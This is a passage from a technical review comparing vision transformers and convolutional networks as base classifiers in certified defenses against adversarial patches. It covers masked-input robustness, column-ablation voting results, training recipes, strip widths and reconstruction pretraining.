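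Their results also show that a transformer depends little on any one tile. Removing the most influential tile lowered the confidence of a conventionally trained ViT-B by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the top 20, about a tenth of the image, lowered it by 0.20, but by only 0.08 in a model first trained to reconstruct images from a fraction of their tiles. That training may explain the smaller drop, but so could lower confidence to begin with.

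Kang and colleagues add only illustrations of missingness bias. They show eight masked photographs that transformers classify correctly after token dropping and ResNet-50 gets wrong, including a panda that ResNet-50 labels a soccer ball. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Repairing the convolutional network

If blanks are the problem, a convolutional network that handles them better should catch up without any attention. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with a method called layer masking, which carries the mask through the network together with the image:

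1. Before each convolution, it erases everything in the masked area.
2. It fills a thin margin around the visible region with averages of the neighboring visible values, so that the filter meets no sudden jump.
3. After the convolution, it updates the mask. Any result that depends on at least one visible value counts as visible.
4. At the end, it divides the average over the grid by the visible share of the grid, which undoes the dilution.

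The network keeps its learned weights and needs no retraining. The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy as 16×16 tiles are removed in random order, from none to the whole image. The second network was trained with a newer recipe whose distortions include gray gaps.

| Treatment of removed tiles | Ordinary training | Training with gray gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.1% | 65.1% |
| Gray | 24.0% | 72.3% |
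| Layer masking | 57.7% | 60.5% |

Layer masking more than triples the ordinary network's accuracy compared with black tiles. The weights are identical and the network has no attention, so the improvement comes entirely from how it handles the missing tiles. With half of the tiles gone, accuracy stayed above 70%, about what Naseer and colleagues measured for DeiT-S. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the images in this experiment seem to have been easier than the full validation set. Balasubramanian and Feizi still found DeiT models more robust than ResNets that used layer masking.

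The right-hand column shows that training can have the same effect. The network trained on images with gray gaps performed best with gray tiles and worse with layer masking. It had apparently learned to treat gray gaps as missing content, so hiding them brought no benefit. The newer training recipe also differs from the old one in other ways, so the gaps may not be the only cause.

Without layer masking, ResNet-50 averaged 34.0% when the most important tiles were blacked out first, but only 18.1% when tiles were blacked out in random order. Random removal hurt more because it left scattered black squares, which look like a crossword puzzle, rather than a solid black area. Layer masking restored the expected order, with 48.4% for the most important tiles first and 57.7% for random removal.

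Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested which step of the method matters. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and ordering the removals, accuracy was 38.8% with black and 44.0% with gray. Layer masking reached 45.0% when zeros replaced the smooth margin, and 56.0% in full. Clearing the blank area and correcting the average therefore achieve little as long as the hard edge remains. Of the ways blanks might harm a convolutional network, false contours at the edge have the best experimental support.

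Sparse convolutions fix the problem more thoroughly. They compute results only at visible positions, so the blank area never enters the calculation and the visible region doesn't grow from layer to layer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, mention SparK, a system that uses them to handle irregularly masked input. SparK and ConvNeXt V2, a later convolutional design, both use sparse convolutions during pre-training, when the network learns to reconstruct the hidden parts of an image. Afterwards the networks go back to ordinary convolutions and classify whole images, so their published accuracies don't measure how well sparse convolutions would classify a narrow strip. The pre-training does show that a convolutional network can learn from heavily masked images without processing the blanks.

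Li and colleagues compared ViT-S and ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, using the same final training recipe for both. Pre-training on masked images made both networks much more robust to missing tiles, as did cutting out parts of the training images. The transformer still did better, and its accuracy held up longer as more tiles were removed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater freedom of self-attention. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of attention because it changes the whole architecture.

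### Scattered tiles and narrow strips

Most of these experiments remove many small squares, whereas a column ablation keeps one strip with two straight edges, and the shape of the mask matters a great deal. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) compared versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. They placed gray shapes over photographs of 18 types of vehicle. On complete images, a ResNet version and a transformer with 16-pixel tiles, ViT-B/16, had the same accuracy (34.8%), and a transformer with 32-pixel tiles, ViT-B/32, was slightly less accurate. The table gives average accuracy over all degrees of covering, as a percentage of each model's accuracy on complete images.

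| Shape of the covered area | ResNet | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solid area growing from the left | 72.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% | 60.6% |
| Random cells of a 10×10 grid | 48.9% | 64.5% | 57.5% |
| Thin streaks, like rain | 32.6% | 54.7% | 45.9% |
| Small dots, like snow | 38.2% | 60.0% | 50.2% |

Under a single solid mask, the networks perform almost equally well. The transformers' lead is largest under fine, scattered masks, which have the most edges. The vertical bars are the masks most like column ablations because they leave vertical strips visible, and under them the transformers lead by 4.5 to 10.6 points. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, with roughly 30 images per class, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the pattern fits the edge explanation, and Jain and colleagues likewise found that missingness bias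 weakens when the removed squares are very large.

The false contours at mask edges could disturb a similar share of the visible image in a column ablation as when half of the tiles are blacked out at random. The random tiles create about 2,900 pixels of boundary between visible and masked areas. A column ablation creates only 448, but it also leaves much less of the image visible, so both have about one pixel of boundary for every nine visible pixels.

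Transformers don't seem to be better at recognizing incomplete objects in general. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects that appear only as scattered dots or short line segments. Among models trained on the standard ImageNet data, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These images are very different from masked photographs, but the result counts against the idea that attention is simply better at assembling fragments.

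### Newer convolutional networks

ResNet-50's weakness may be partly due to its age, since it dates from 2015. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer that is equal in size and compute. They replaced tiles with tiles from other images instead of blanking them out. ConvNeXt lost accuracy much faster than Swin as the number of foreign tiles rose. When they pasted unrelated objects over 10% to 30% of each ImageNet image, the small ConvNeXt averaged 49.4% accuracy and the small Swin 60.4%, although the two were practically equal on complete images (83.1% and 83.2%).

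This experiment has no blanks, so the handling of blanks can't explain the result. Something else about Swin helps it discount irrelevant content. Lee and colleagues suggest that long-range attention in the early layers is responsible, but Swin is weak evidence for that because its first layers restrict attention to windows 28 pixels wide. If attention explains Swin's lead, the useful property is probably that the attention weights depend on the content, not that they reach across the image from the start.

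The lead also depends on the test. In photographs with a real object in front of the target, the small ConvNeXt beat the small Swin by 48.4% to 44.3%, but the tiny Swin beat the tiny ConvNeXt by 41.9% to 40.4%. In computer-generated scenes with an occluding object, ConvNeXt was ahead at both sizes. These figures are top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right class was among the model's top five predictions.

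Lee and colleagues then retrained ConvNeXt and Swin on images with foreign tiles mixed in. They call this method Patch Mixing, where the patches are ordinary image tiles. On foreign tiles, the retrained ConvNeXt matched the original Swin, while Swin's own results barely changed. When 32×32-pixel tiles were missing, the retrained ConvNeXt did better than the original Swin and about as well as the retrained Swin. The method helped much less with pasted objects, where the small ConvNeXt gained only 0.7 points and stayed about ten points behind Swin.

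### When the networks train on ablations

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks trained on few or no largely blank images. A certified defense trains its base classifiers on ablated images, which removes much of the problem. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the tiles missing from every image, its missingness bias shrank considerably. ViT-S with token dropping behaved much the same before and after such training. The collapse to 0.1% in the early test is therefore a poor guide to how ResNet-50 performs inside a defense.

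A smaller gap remains when both kinds of network are trained on masked images. Salman and colleagues trained them on column ablations, and ViT-S was still up to 12 percentage points more accurate on such images than ResNet-50. Token dropping can't account for this gap, because they found that dropping fully masked tokens hardly changes a trained transformer's accuracy. Dropping them mainly makes their defense faster.

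One possible explanation for the remaining gap is the shape of the strip. It is 19 pixels wide and 224 pixels tall, and the network may need to connect details near the top and bottom. Convolutional filters are usually square, so the receptive field grows sideways into the black area as much as it grows vertically. Even when centered on the strip, a 100×100-pixel receptive field is 81% masked. Attention can link two tiles at opposite ends of the strip without taking in anything from the sides.

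This explanation is inferred from the architecture, and no experiment described here tests it. Differences in pre-training or in how well each network learns from ablations could also produce the gap. Training a convolutional network with sparse filters on column ablations would help settle the question. If it matched a transformer of the same size, the blanks would explain the remaining gap as well. If it still fell short, the case for attention itself would be much stronger.

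## Measured accuracy of transformers and convolutional networks on ablations

Salman and colleagues tested the two architectures inside a certified defense by exchanging the base classifier and keeping the rest of Levine and Feizi's voting scheme. They formed three pairs of networks of roughly similar size, and in every pair the convolutional network is the larger one:

- ViT-Tiny or ViT-T (5 million parameters) and ResNet-18 (12 million)
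- ViT-Small or ViT-S (22 million) and ResNet-50 (26 million)
- ViT-Base or ViT-B (86 million) and WRN-101-2, a widened ResNet with 101 layers (126 million)

All six networks started from published ImageNet weights and trained for another 30 epochs on column ablations 19 pixels wide, with the strip in a random position each time. They used the same optimizer, learning rate and image distortions. For certification, each network classified all 224 ablations of an image, and each classification counted as one vote.

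### The size-matched pairs

ViT-S was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on single ablations. Certified accuracy also depends on how the correct classifications are spread across images, so it may not differ by the same amount. Suppose one network classifies every strip correctly in half of the images and no strip correctly in the other half, while a second network classifies half of the strips correctly in every image. Both classify 50% of ablations correctly. The first certifies half of the images against a 32-pixel patch. The second gets 112 correct votes per image, so it certifies an image only if no wrong class receives more than 11 of the other 112 votes.

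The table gives the results of the full vote on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 23-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Certified, 39-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 52.3% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
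| WRN-101-2 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% |

Against 32-pixel patches, the transformers lead by 3.1, 13.3 and 10.2 points. ViT-S outperforms WRN-101-2, which has almost six times as many parameters. The transformers' votes are also more one-sided. Of the images each model classified correctly, 50% were certified for ViT-S and 36% for ResNet-50.

Salman and colleagues repeated the certification with two other strip widths and two other strides, and the transformer stayed ahead in every pair. These tests reuse the same six trained networks, so they don't show whether retraining would give the same result.

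The gaps are smaller on CIFAR-10, where the strips are 4 pixels wide and the images are 32. Against 2×2 patches, the transformers lead by 3.0, 3.4 and 4.2 points, and ViT-B has the highest certified accuracy at 78.1%. The column labels in one appendix table are evidently in the wrong order, since they don't match the paper's other results. As printed, that table puts ResNet-18 ahead of ViT-T on CIFAR-10.

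### Weak points of the comparison

Surprisingly, ResNet-50 certified fewer images than the smaller ResNet-18 at every patch size, although it is more than six points more accurate as an ordinary classifier. Something about the training or the narrow strips must have hurt its performance, so the 13.3-point gap in the middle pair is probably larger than the effect of the architecture alone.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. Changing the strip width raised ViT-S's certified accuracy by only 1.3 points. With each network at its best width, the gap in certified accuracy was about six points.

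The starting weights differed too. The ResNets came from the TorchVision library, and the transformers were DeiT models, whose original training already included images with parts erased. Before training on ablations, the DeiT models were also 2.3 to 3.6 points more accurate than the ResNets on complete images. In the smallest pair, this initial advantage is larger than the transformer's final lead of 1.7 points in clean accuracy. It is much too small to account directly for the leads of 12.0 and 7.9 points in the other two pairs, but the earlier training on incomplete images may have helped in ways that accuracy on complete images doesn't measure.

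Salman and colleagues didn't train a ResNet with DeiT's recipe or a transformer with the ResNets' recipe, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training. Jain and colleagues used the same basic training distortions for both architectures and still found that missing tiles affected ViT-S less than ResNet-50, but they didn't measure certified accuracy.

ResNets overfitted severely when trained on ablations for too long, so Salman and colleagues used an earlier, better checkpoint for each, a choice that favored the convolutional networks. They report that this step alone improved on Levine and Feizi's published ResNet-50 result by nearly ten points. That would put a ResNet-50 at about 24% against 2% patches, well above the 18.3% in the main comparison.

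### A second comparison with a different winner

In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) developed ECViT, a transformer defense with its own training method. They also put four ordinary networks into the voting scheme as baselines. Their large convolutional network was ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant that divides its filters into parallel groups. It has 89 million parameters, which makes it closer in size to ViT-B than WRN-101-2 is.

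The next table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches, measured on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Network | 19-pixel strips | 25-pixel strips | 37-pixel strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 63.9% / 27.8% | 66.5% / 28.6% | 69.0% / 28.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.0% / 23.5% | 64.7% / 24.7% | 67.6% / 21.9% |
| ViT-B | 66.9% / 28.7% | 70.6% / 31.1% | 74.7% / 31.9% |
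| ResNeXt-101 | 69.4% / 35.0% | 72.0% / 36.0% | 74.9% / 36.7% |

ViT-S again beats ResNet-50, by 3.9 to 6.2 points of certified accuracy. But ResNeXt-101 beats ViT-B by 4.8 to 6.3 points, the opposite of what Salman and colleagues found for their larger pair of models.

The order changes again on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues measured certified accuracy against 2×2 patches of 78.1% for ViT-B and 69.3% for ResNeXt-101. So ResNeXt-101 isn't always the better base classifier, even under one group's training methods.

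Both groups tested ResNet-50, ViT-S and ViT-B on ImageNet with 19-pixel strips. Chen and colleagues measured certified accuracy 5.2 points higher than Salman and colleagues did for ResNet-50, but 3.8 points lower for ViT-S and 9.6 points lower for ViT-B. The studies thus disagree about large networks because the later one found both higher accuracy for convolutional networks and lower accuracy for transformers.

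In this study, ViT-B certified only 0.9 points more images than ViT-S, although it is four times as large. In the earlier study, the difference was 6.7 points. Each study has one network that gained little or nothing from its larger size, and that network did worse in the study's most striking comparison.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

The two groups used the same strips and the same 2Δ condition, but much else was different.

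| | Salman and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | TorchVision ResNets, DeiT transformers | ImageNet weights from the timm library, versions not named |
| Optimizer and learning rate | SGD, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00002 |
| Training on ablations | 30 epochs | 120 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Early stopping | Yes, for ResNets | Not mentioned |
| Votes per ablation | One | One for each class that scores above 0.2 |
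| Fully masked tokens | Dropped | Kept in the plain transformers |

The last difference is the most obvious possible explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that attention draws on the redundant blank areas, which harms accuracy. If so, keeping the masked tokens would have put their plain transformers at a disadvantage.

Three results make this an unlikely explanation for most of the reversal. Dropping the masked tokens hardly changed accuracy in the tests by Salman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the two groups' ViT-B models both certified 78.1% of images against 2×2 patches, although only one group dropped the tokens. On ImageNet, ECViT-S, which drops the tokens and adds the special training, certified only 1.1 percentage points more images than the plain ViT-S with 19-pixel strips, while the corresponding gap for ViT-B was 12.0 points. For this explanation to hold, blank tokens would have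 to harm the large transformer far more than the small one, and only on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues vary the stages of ECViT's training but don't report a version that only drops the tokens, so their results can't rule this out.

The voting rule is a more promising explanation. With a threshold of 0.2, an ablation whose best class scores 0.15 casts no vote, even if that class is correct, whereas it would count fully under the rule of one vote per ablation. The threshold also removes some weak wrong votes, but a certificate against 32-pixel patches still needs a lead of more than 100 votes. A network that is usually right but gives low scores could therefore choose the correct class and fail to certify it.

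With 37-pixel strips, Chen and colleagues' ViT-B had a higher clean accuracy than Salman and colleagues' (74.7% against 73.2%) but a much lower certified accuracy (31.9% against 38.2%). The differences for ViT-S were in the same directions but smaller. For ResNet-50, by contrast, the share of correct answers that were certified was similar in both studies.

This evidence is only circumstantial. ECViT-B certified about 41% of images despite the threshold, so the threshold can explain the reversal only if the plain ViT-B was less confident. Levine and Feizi found little difference between the voting rules on CIFAR-10, but low scores are probably much more common when a network must choose among 1,000 classes from a narrow strip. Chen and colleagues could have tested the explanation without retraining by counting one vote per ablation for the same networks, but they give no such figures.

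The remaining differences all concern training. Chen and colleagues trained four times as long with almost no weight decay, a penalty that discourages overfitting. ViT-B may have overfitted as a result, although ResNeXt-101 apparently performed well with the same training. The starting weights may also matter, because timm offers some networks in several versions with different pre-training. Neither paper separates the effects of the optimizer, the length of training and the starting weights, or reports how much accuracy varies between repeated training runs.

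Training can change results as much as architecture does. Levine and Feizi's ResNet-50 had 14.0% certified accuracy against 2% patches, while Chen and colleagues reached 24.7% with the same architecture and 25-pixel strips. This 10.7-point improvement is slightly larger than ViT-B's lead over WRN-101-2.

Later work suggests that the plain ViT-B of Chen and colleagues was unusually weak. *MRCert* lists 41.4% for ViP, another transformer defense that uses voting. VOT reaches 41.2%, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* reports 41.0%. These defenses differ in training or in how they test for a certificate, so they aren't replications, but their results are all much closer to 38.3% than to 28.7%. None of these papers repeats the ResNeXt-101 result.

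### Newer convolutional networks

ResNet-50, WRN-101-2 and ResNeXt-101 are designs from 2015 to 2017. A newer network such as ConvNeXt would be a fairer test of convolution. Work on double masking uses ConvNeXt, but double masking keeps most of the image visible.

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared ConvNeXt-Tiny (about 29 million parameters) with ViT-B and an updated ResNet-50. They used a quick approximate search to find the mask positions that most impaired each network's classification, then trained the network on those positions. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with a set of 36 masks.

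| Network | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 66.5% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny has a third of ViT-B's parameters, but it beats ViT-B against the smallest patches and comes within 1.3 points of it against 2% patches. Better training helped the older design, ResNetV2-50, most. Against 2% patches, ResNetV2-50 gained 4.6 points over ordinary training with randomly placed masks, while ConvNeXt-Tiny gained 3.5 and ViT-B gained 1.9.

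These masks hide much less of the image than column ablations do. Against 3% patches, each of the 36 masks measures 69×69 pixels, so two of them hide at most 19% of the image. A column ablation with a 19-pixel strip hides about 92%. Saha and colleagues also tested a set of nine 100×100-pixel masks, two of which can hide up to 40%. ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-Tiny against 3% patches was 4.1 points with these larger masks, up from 2.9 with the set of 36. The lead might grow further when almost everything is hidden, but results from two sets of masks are weak evidence for that.

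The PatchCURE experiments come closer to testing networks on narrow views of an image. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet from scratch with a modern recipe. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with filters so small that each final feature depends on only a small square of the image. For comparison, they restricted the attention in ViT-B to separate groups of tokens. ViT-B had the advantage of pretraining in which it reconstructed masked images, but neither network was trained on data outside the standard ImageNet set.

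The undefended BagNet was 73.0% accurate with 33-pixel squares, and the undefended ViT-B was 72.7% accurate with 32-pixel squares. According to Chen and colleagues, this BagNet has 18 million parameters, about a fifth as many as ViT-B. A convolutional network can evidently recognize objects well from small regions when it never has to process a masked background. But both networks combine evidence from many squares before choosing a label, so these figures don't measure how well either would classify a single square.

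With the defense added, which masks features instead of counting votes, Xiang and colleagues' transformer certified 46.8% of images against 32-pixel patches and BagNet certified 42.2%. They attribute the advantage of transformers to their robustness to masking. The transformer may also benefit because its squares, unlike BagNet's, don't overlap, so a patch may reach a smaller share of its features. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

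Three more recent papers don't settle the matter either, and none of them tests ConvNeXt or a similar network on column ablations. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defense, uses ResNetV2-50, ViT-B and ResMLP, which has neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares a ResNet-50 of 25.5 million parameters with transformers of 86.6 million and 112 million. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* replaces the ResNet in an older voting defense with ViT-B to follow current practice.

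### How large the advantage is

The evidence for transformers is strongest for networks of about 25 million parameters. Both groups found that ViT-S certified more ImageNet images than ResNet-50, although the groups used different training methods and voting rules. When each network used its best strip width, ViT-S led by about six points in one study and four in the other. These figures are better estimates of its advantage than the 13.3-point lead at a fixed width of 19 pixels. They apply only to ResNet-50 with older training, since nobody has tested a modern convolutional network of this size in the same way.

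The evidence doesn't clearly favor either transformers or convolutional networks at nearly 90 million parameters. In the stronger result for each architecture across the two studies, both with 37-pixel strips, ResNeXt-101 had 74.9% clean and 36.7% certified accuracy, while ViT-B had 73.2% and 38.2%. The voting rules differed, so a gap of 1.5 points in either direction means little. The transformers with certified accuracy above 40% also used better training or a tighter test, and no one has applied the same improvements to a large convolutional network.

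Speed also matters in choosing a base classifier. Chen and colleagues needed 568 seconds to process 1,024 images with ResNeXt-101 and 137 seconds with the plain ViT-B, even though the transformer processed every masked token. Among the smaller networks, ResNet-50 was faster than ViT-S, taking 69 seconds compared with 87, so a transformer of that size needs token dropping to be the faster choice.

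## Training the base classifier and choosing the ablation width

An ordinary classifier learns from complete photographs, so researchers train the base classifier on ablations before using it in a vote. The ImageNet recipe of Salman and colleagues, which several later defenses have kept, starts from published weights and runs for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). On each pass, the program crops every image at random, sometimes flips it horizontally and varies its colors. It then keeps one 19-pixel-wide strip at a random position and sets all other pixels to zero. The network learns to predict the image's label from this strip.

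Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network, is fairly quick. The largest network, WRN-101-2, took about two days on one V100 graphics processor, and the smallest ones took a few hours. The pretrained weights matter most on CIFAR-10, which is too small to train a vision transformer well from scratch. For this dataset, the experimenters took a 4-pixel strip from the 32×32 image, then enlarged the ablation to 224×224 pixels, the input size of the pretrained networks.

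Training on masked images also helps defenses that mask only a small part of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends such a defense to photographs with several labels. Fine-tuning its vision transformer on partly masked images raised certified average precision, a measure of how reliably the model finds the right labels, by 6 to 7 points. Average precision on unattacked images rose by only about 2 points.

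### Black pixels and early stopping

Salman and colleagues found that the extra color channels Levine and Feizi had used to mark masked pixels were unnecessary, and replicated the earlier results with masked pixels set to zero. A masked pixel then has the same value as a black one, but the mask always covers everything outside a strip of known width, and the network learns this pattern during fine-tuning. Zeros are also convenient because published networks accept only three color channels. The guarantee is unaffected because the fill doesn't depend on the hidden pixels.

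Early stopping, which keeps the weights from when accuracy on held-out images was highest, made a bigger difference for the ResNets. They probably overfit to ablations partly because many strips show no part of the labeled object. A network can reduce its training error on a strip of empty sky labeled "goldfinch" only by relying on the background or memorizing the strip.

ResNet-50 certified only 18.3% of images in the main comparison, while Levine and Feizi had reached about 24% after early stopping raised their result by nearly ten points. The width of the training strips may explain the difference. Levine and Feizi trained on 25-pixel strips, while the main comparison used 19-pixel strips, and a separate experiment found that ResNet-50 learned much better from wider strips.

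Early stopping may not be the only way to limit the overfitting. Chen and colleagues don't mention it, but their ResNet-50 reached a similar certified accuracy after 120 epochs, perhaps because their learning rate was much lower.

### The best strip width

A wider strip shows the base classifier more of the object, but each extra pixel of width raises the required lead by two votes. If only two classes received votes, the winner would need 163 of the 224 votes with 19-pixel strips, and 181 with 37-pixel strips, to certify an image against a 32-pixel patch.

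Salman and colleagues measured the net effect on ImageNet by changing the ablation width at test time. The table shows results for one ViT-B trained on 19-pixel strips and certified at three widths.

| Strip width | Lead needed, 32-pixel patch | Clean accuracy | Certified, 23-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Certified, 39-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | More than 100 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
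| 25 pixels | More than 112 | 71.1% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| 37 pixels | More than 136 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |

From the narrowest strips to the widest, clean accuracy rises by 3.9 points while certified accuracy stays almost the same, because the individual votes improve just enough to make up for the larger lead that certification requires. In the other five networks, clean accuracy rises by 3.3 to 6.3 points, and certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches varies by at most 1.4 points across the three widths. A defender can therefore widen the strips to gain clean accuracy without retraining, although wider strips take longer to process.

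Width matters much more on smaller images. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found that 4-pixel strips gave the highest certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues confirmed this and saw accuracy drop steeply at larger widths. The best width didn't seem to depend on the patch size, so one trained network can defend against patches of many sizes. Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, with images 28 pixels wide and 5×5 patches, also show a steep drop.

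| Strip width | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | About 12 of 28 | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| 3 pixels | About 14 of 28 | 97.7% | 47.2% |
| 5 pixels | About 18 of 28 | 98.3% | 25.7% |
| 7 pixels | About 22 of 28 | 98.6% | 15.9% |
| 9 pixels | About 26 of 28 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Widening the strips from 2 to 5 pixels on MNIST halves certified accuracy, while widening them from 19 to 37 pixels on ImageNet leaves it level. The larger required lead can't fully explain this difference, because it grows by about the same amount in both cases, from 43% to 64% of the number of strips on MNIST and from 45% to 61% on ImageNet.

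The results probably differ because wider strips improve the votes more on ImageNet than on MNIST. An ImageNet classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes, and a few more pixels of an animal's head can be enough to identify the right one. On MNIST, clean accuracy was already close to 97% with 2-pixel strips, so wider strips had less room to improve it. The comparison is inexact because Levine and Feizi trained a separate network for each width and let it abstain.

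### Training on wider strips

Salman and colleagues also varied the width during training, from 1 to 67 pixels, and certified each network at the width it had trained on. ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27% at its best width, 37 pixels, while ViT-S barely improved.

Almost all of ResNet-50's improvement comes from training on wider strips. When it trained on 19-pixel strips and voted on 37-pixel strips, it certified 19.0% of images, hardly more than the 18.3% it certified when it also voted on 19-pixel strips. ResNet-50 evidently learns poorly from very narrow strips, whereas ViT-S learns from them almost as well as from wide ones. A defender with a transformer can therefore train on narrow strips, which takes less compute, and still vote on wide ones.

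The 27% figure is less certain than the general pattern because Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 did worse with 37-pixel strips than with narrower ones. Their different voting rule or training could have shifted the best width.

### Staged training in ECViT

Fine-tuning asks the network only for a label. ECViT, the defense that Chen and colleagues developed, also trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of the image. The idea comes from language models that learn by predicting missing words. Chen and colleagues considered it too hard to reconstruct a whole image from a narrow strip straight away, because the rest of the picture could contain so many different things. They divided the task into three stages, each lasting 30 epochs on ImageNet:

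1. The network receives about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It receives a band covering 30% of the image and reconstructs a region covering 60%, centered on the band.
3. It receives a strip of the final width b and reconstructs a region covering 30% of the image, centered on the strip.

The target region shrinks along with the visible part, but with 19-pixel strips it shrinks more slowly. It is 1.7 times as large as the visible part in the first stage, twice as large in the second and 3.5 times as large in the third. The network then trains for another 30 epochs as a classifier only, with an attention scheme that processes several strips at once.

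The network doesn't reconstruct the pixels themselves. A separate pretrained network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), converts each tile of the complete image into a code, and the transformer learns to predict the codes in the target region. It learns to classify the image at the same time by minimizing

L = CE(l, Y) + λ · CE(Z_R, H_R)

Here l stands for the class scores and Y for the true label. H_R contains the transformer's outputs for the tiles in the target region, and Z_R contains the correct codes for those tiles. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the right answer. A weight λ of 1,000 balances the influence of the two terms on training.

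Chen and colleagues also tried a distillation version, which uses the outputs of a pretrained vision transformer as targets. The second term is then the distance ‖Z_R − H_R‖₂ between the two sets of outputs.

The paper's pseudocode seems to contain a mistake. It gives the transformer the image to be reconstructed as input, which would reveal the answer. The text describes using the visible strip, which must be the intended input.

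Chen and colleagues tested the stages by training versions that moved on to classification after one, two or three stages, keeping the total number of epochs the same. The table shows results for ECViT-B on ImageNet with VAE codes and 37-pixel strips.

| Reconstruction stages | Clean accuracy | Certified, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 78.0% | 38.8% |
| Two | 78.4% | 40.7% |
| Three | 78.6% | 41.7% |

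The later stages add 2.9 points of certified accuracy but almost no clean accuracy. The gain is similar with 19-pixel strips (2.7 points) but smaller with 25-pixel strips (1.2 points). Distillation also improves with each stage but ends slightly lower, at 40.8% with 37-pixel strips. On CIFAR-10, going from one stage to three raised ECViT-B's certified accuracy against 2×2 patches from 81.5% to 82.8%.

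It is less clear how much reconstruction as a whole contributes, because the experiment has no version trained for the same 120 epochs with the same attention scheme but without reconstruction. Chen and colleagues' plain ViT-B is a poor baseline because it was unusually weak. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a plain ViT-B for only 30 epochs, and it certified nearly as many images at this width as ECViT with one stage.

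For the smaller model, the benefit is doubtful. ECViT-S certified 29.7% of images with 37-pixel strips, while the ordinary fine-tuning used by Salman and colleagues gave ViT-S 30.7%. ECViT-S had higher clean accuracy, though, at 69.9% against 67.1%. Such comparisons are imprecise because the two groups used different voting rules.

### Masked autoencoder pretraining

A defender can also start from a network that has already learned to reconstruct images. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, which needs no labels:

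1. Divide the image into tiles and remove 75% of them at random. With 196 tiles, 49 remain.
2. Pass only the remaining tokens, with their positions, through a vision transformer called the encoder.
3. Add a placeholder for each missing tile, and pass the full set through a much smaller transformer called the decoder.
4. Train both networks to predict the pixels of the missing tiles, using the squared error on those tiles alone.
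5. Discard the decoder and keep the encoder for other tasks.

This method suits column ablations because its encoder learns from small sets of tokens with gaps between them, which is what a base classifier receives when the defense drops the masked tokens. A 19-pixel strip usually leaves 28 tokens, compared with 49 in this method's pretraining and all 196 in conventional training.

The task also requires the network to infer most of the image from a small part of it. If only a few tiles were missing, the network could fill them in by continuing the lines and textures of their neighbors. With three quarters of the image missing, this rarely works, and the network has to rely on what it has learned about objects and scenes. He et al. hypothesize that this is why the method produces useful features.

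"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" compares a standard version, whose encoder receives only the visible tiles during pretraining, with one whose encoder also receives placeholders for the missing tiles. Both were tested on complete images, which contain no placeholders. When the encoder was kept fixed and only a final linear classifier was trained, the standard version reached 73.5% accuracy and the version with placeholders 59.6%. After fine-tuning the whole network, the gap was only 0.7 points. A mismatch between the inputs in pretraining and in later use can therefore lower accuracy substantially, but fine-tuning can recover most of the loss.

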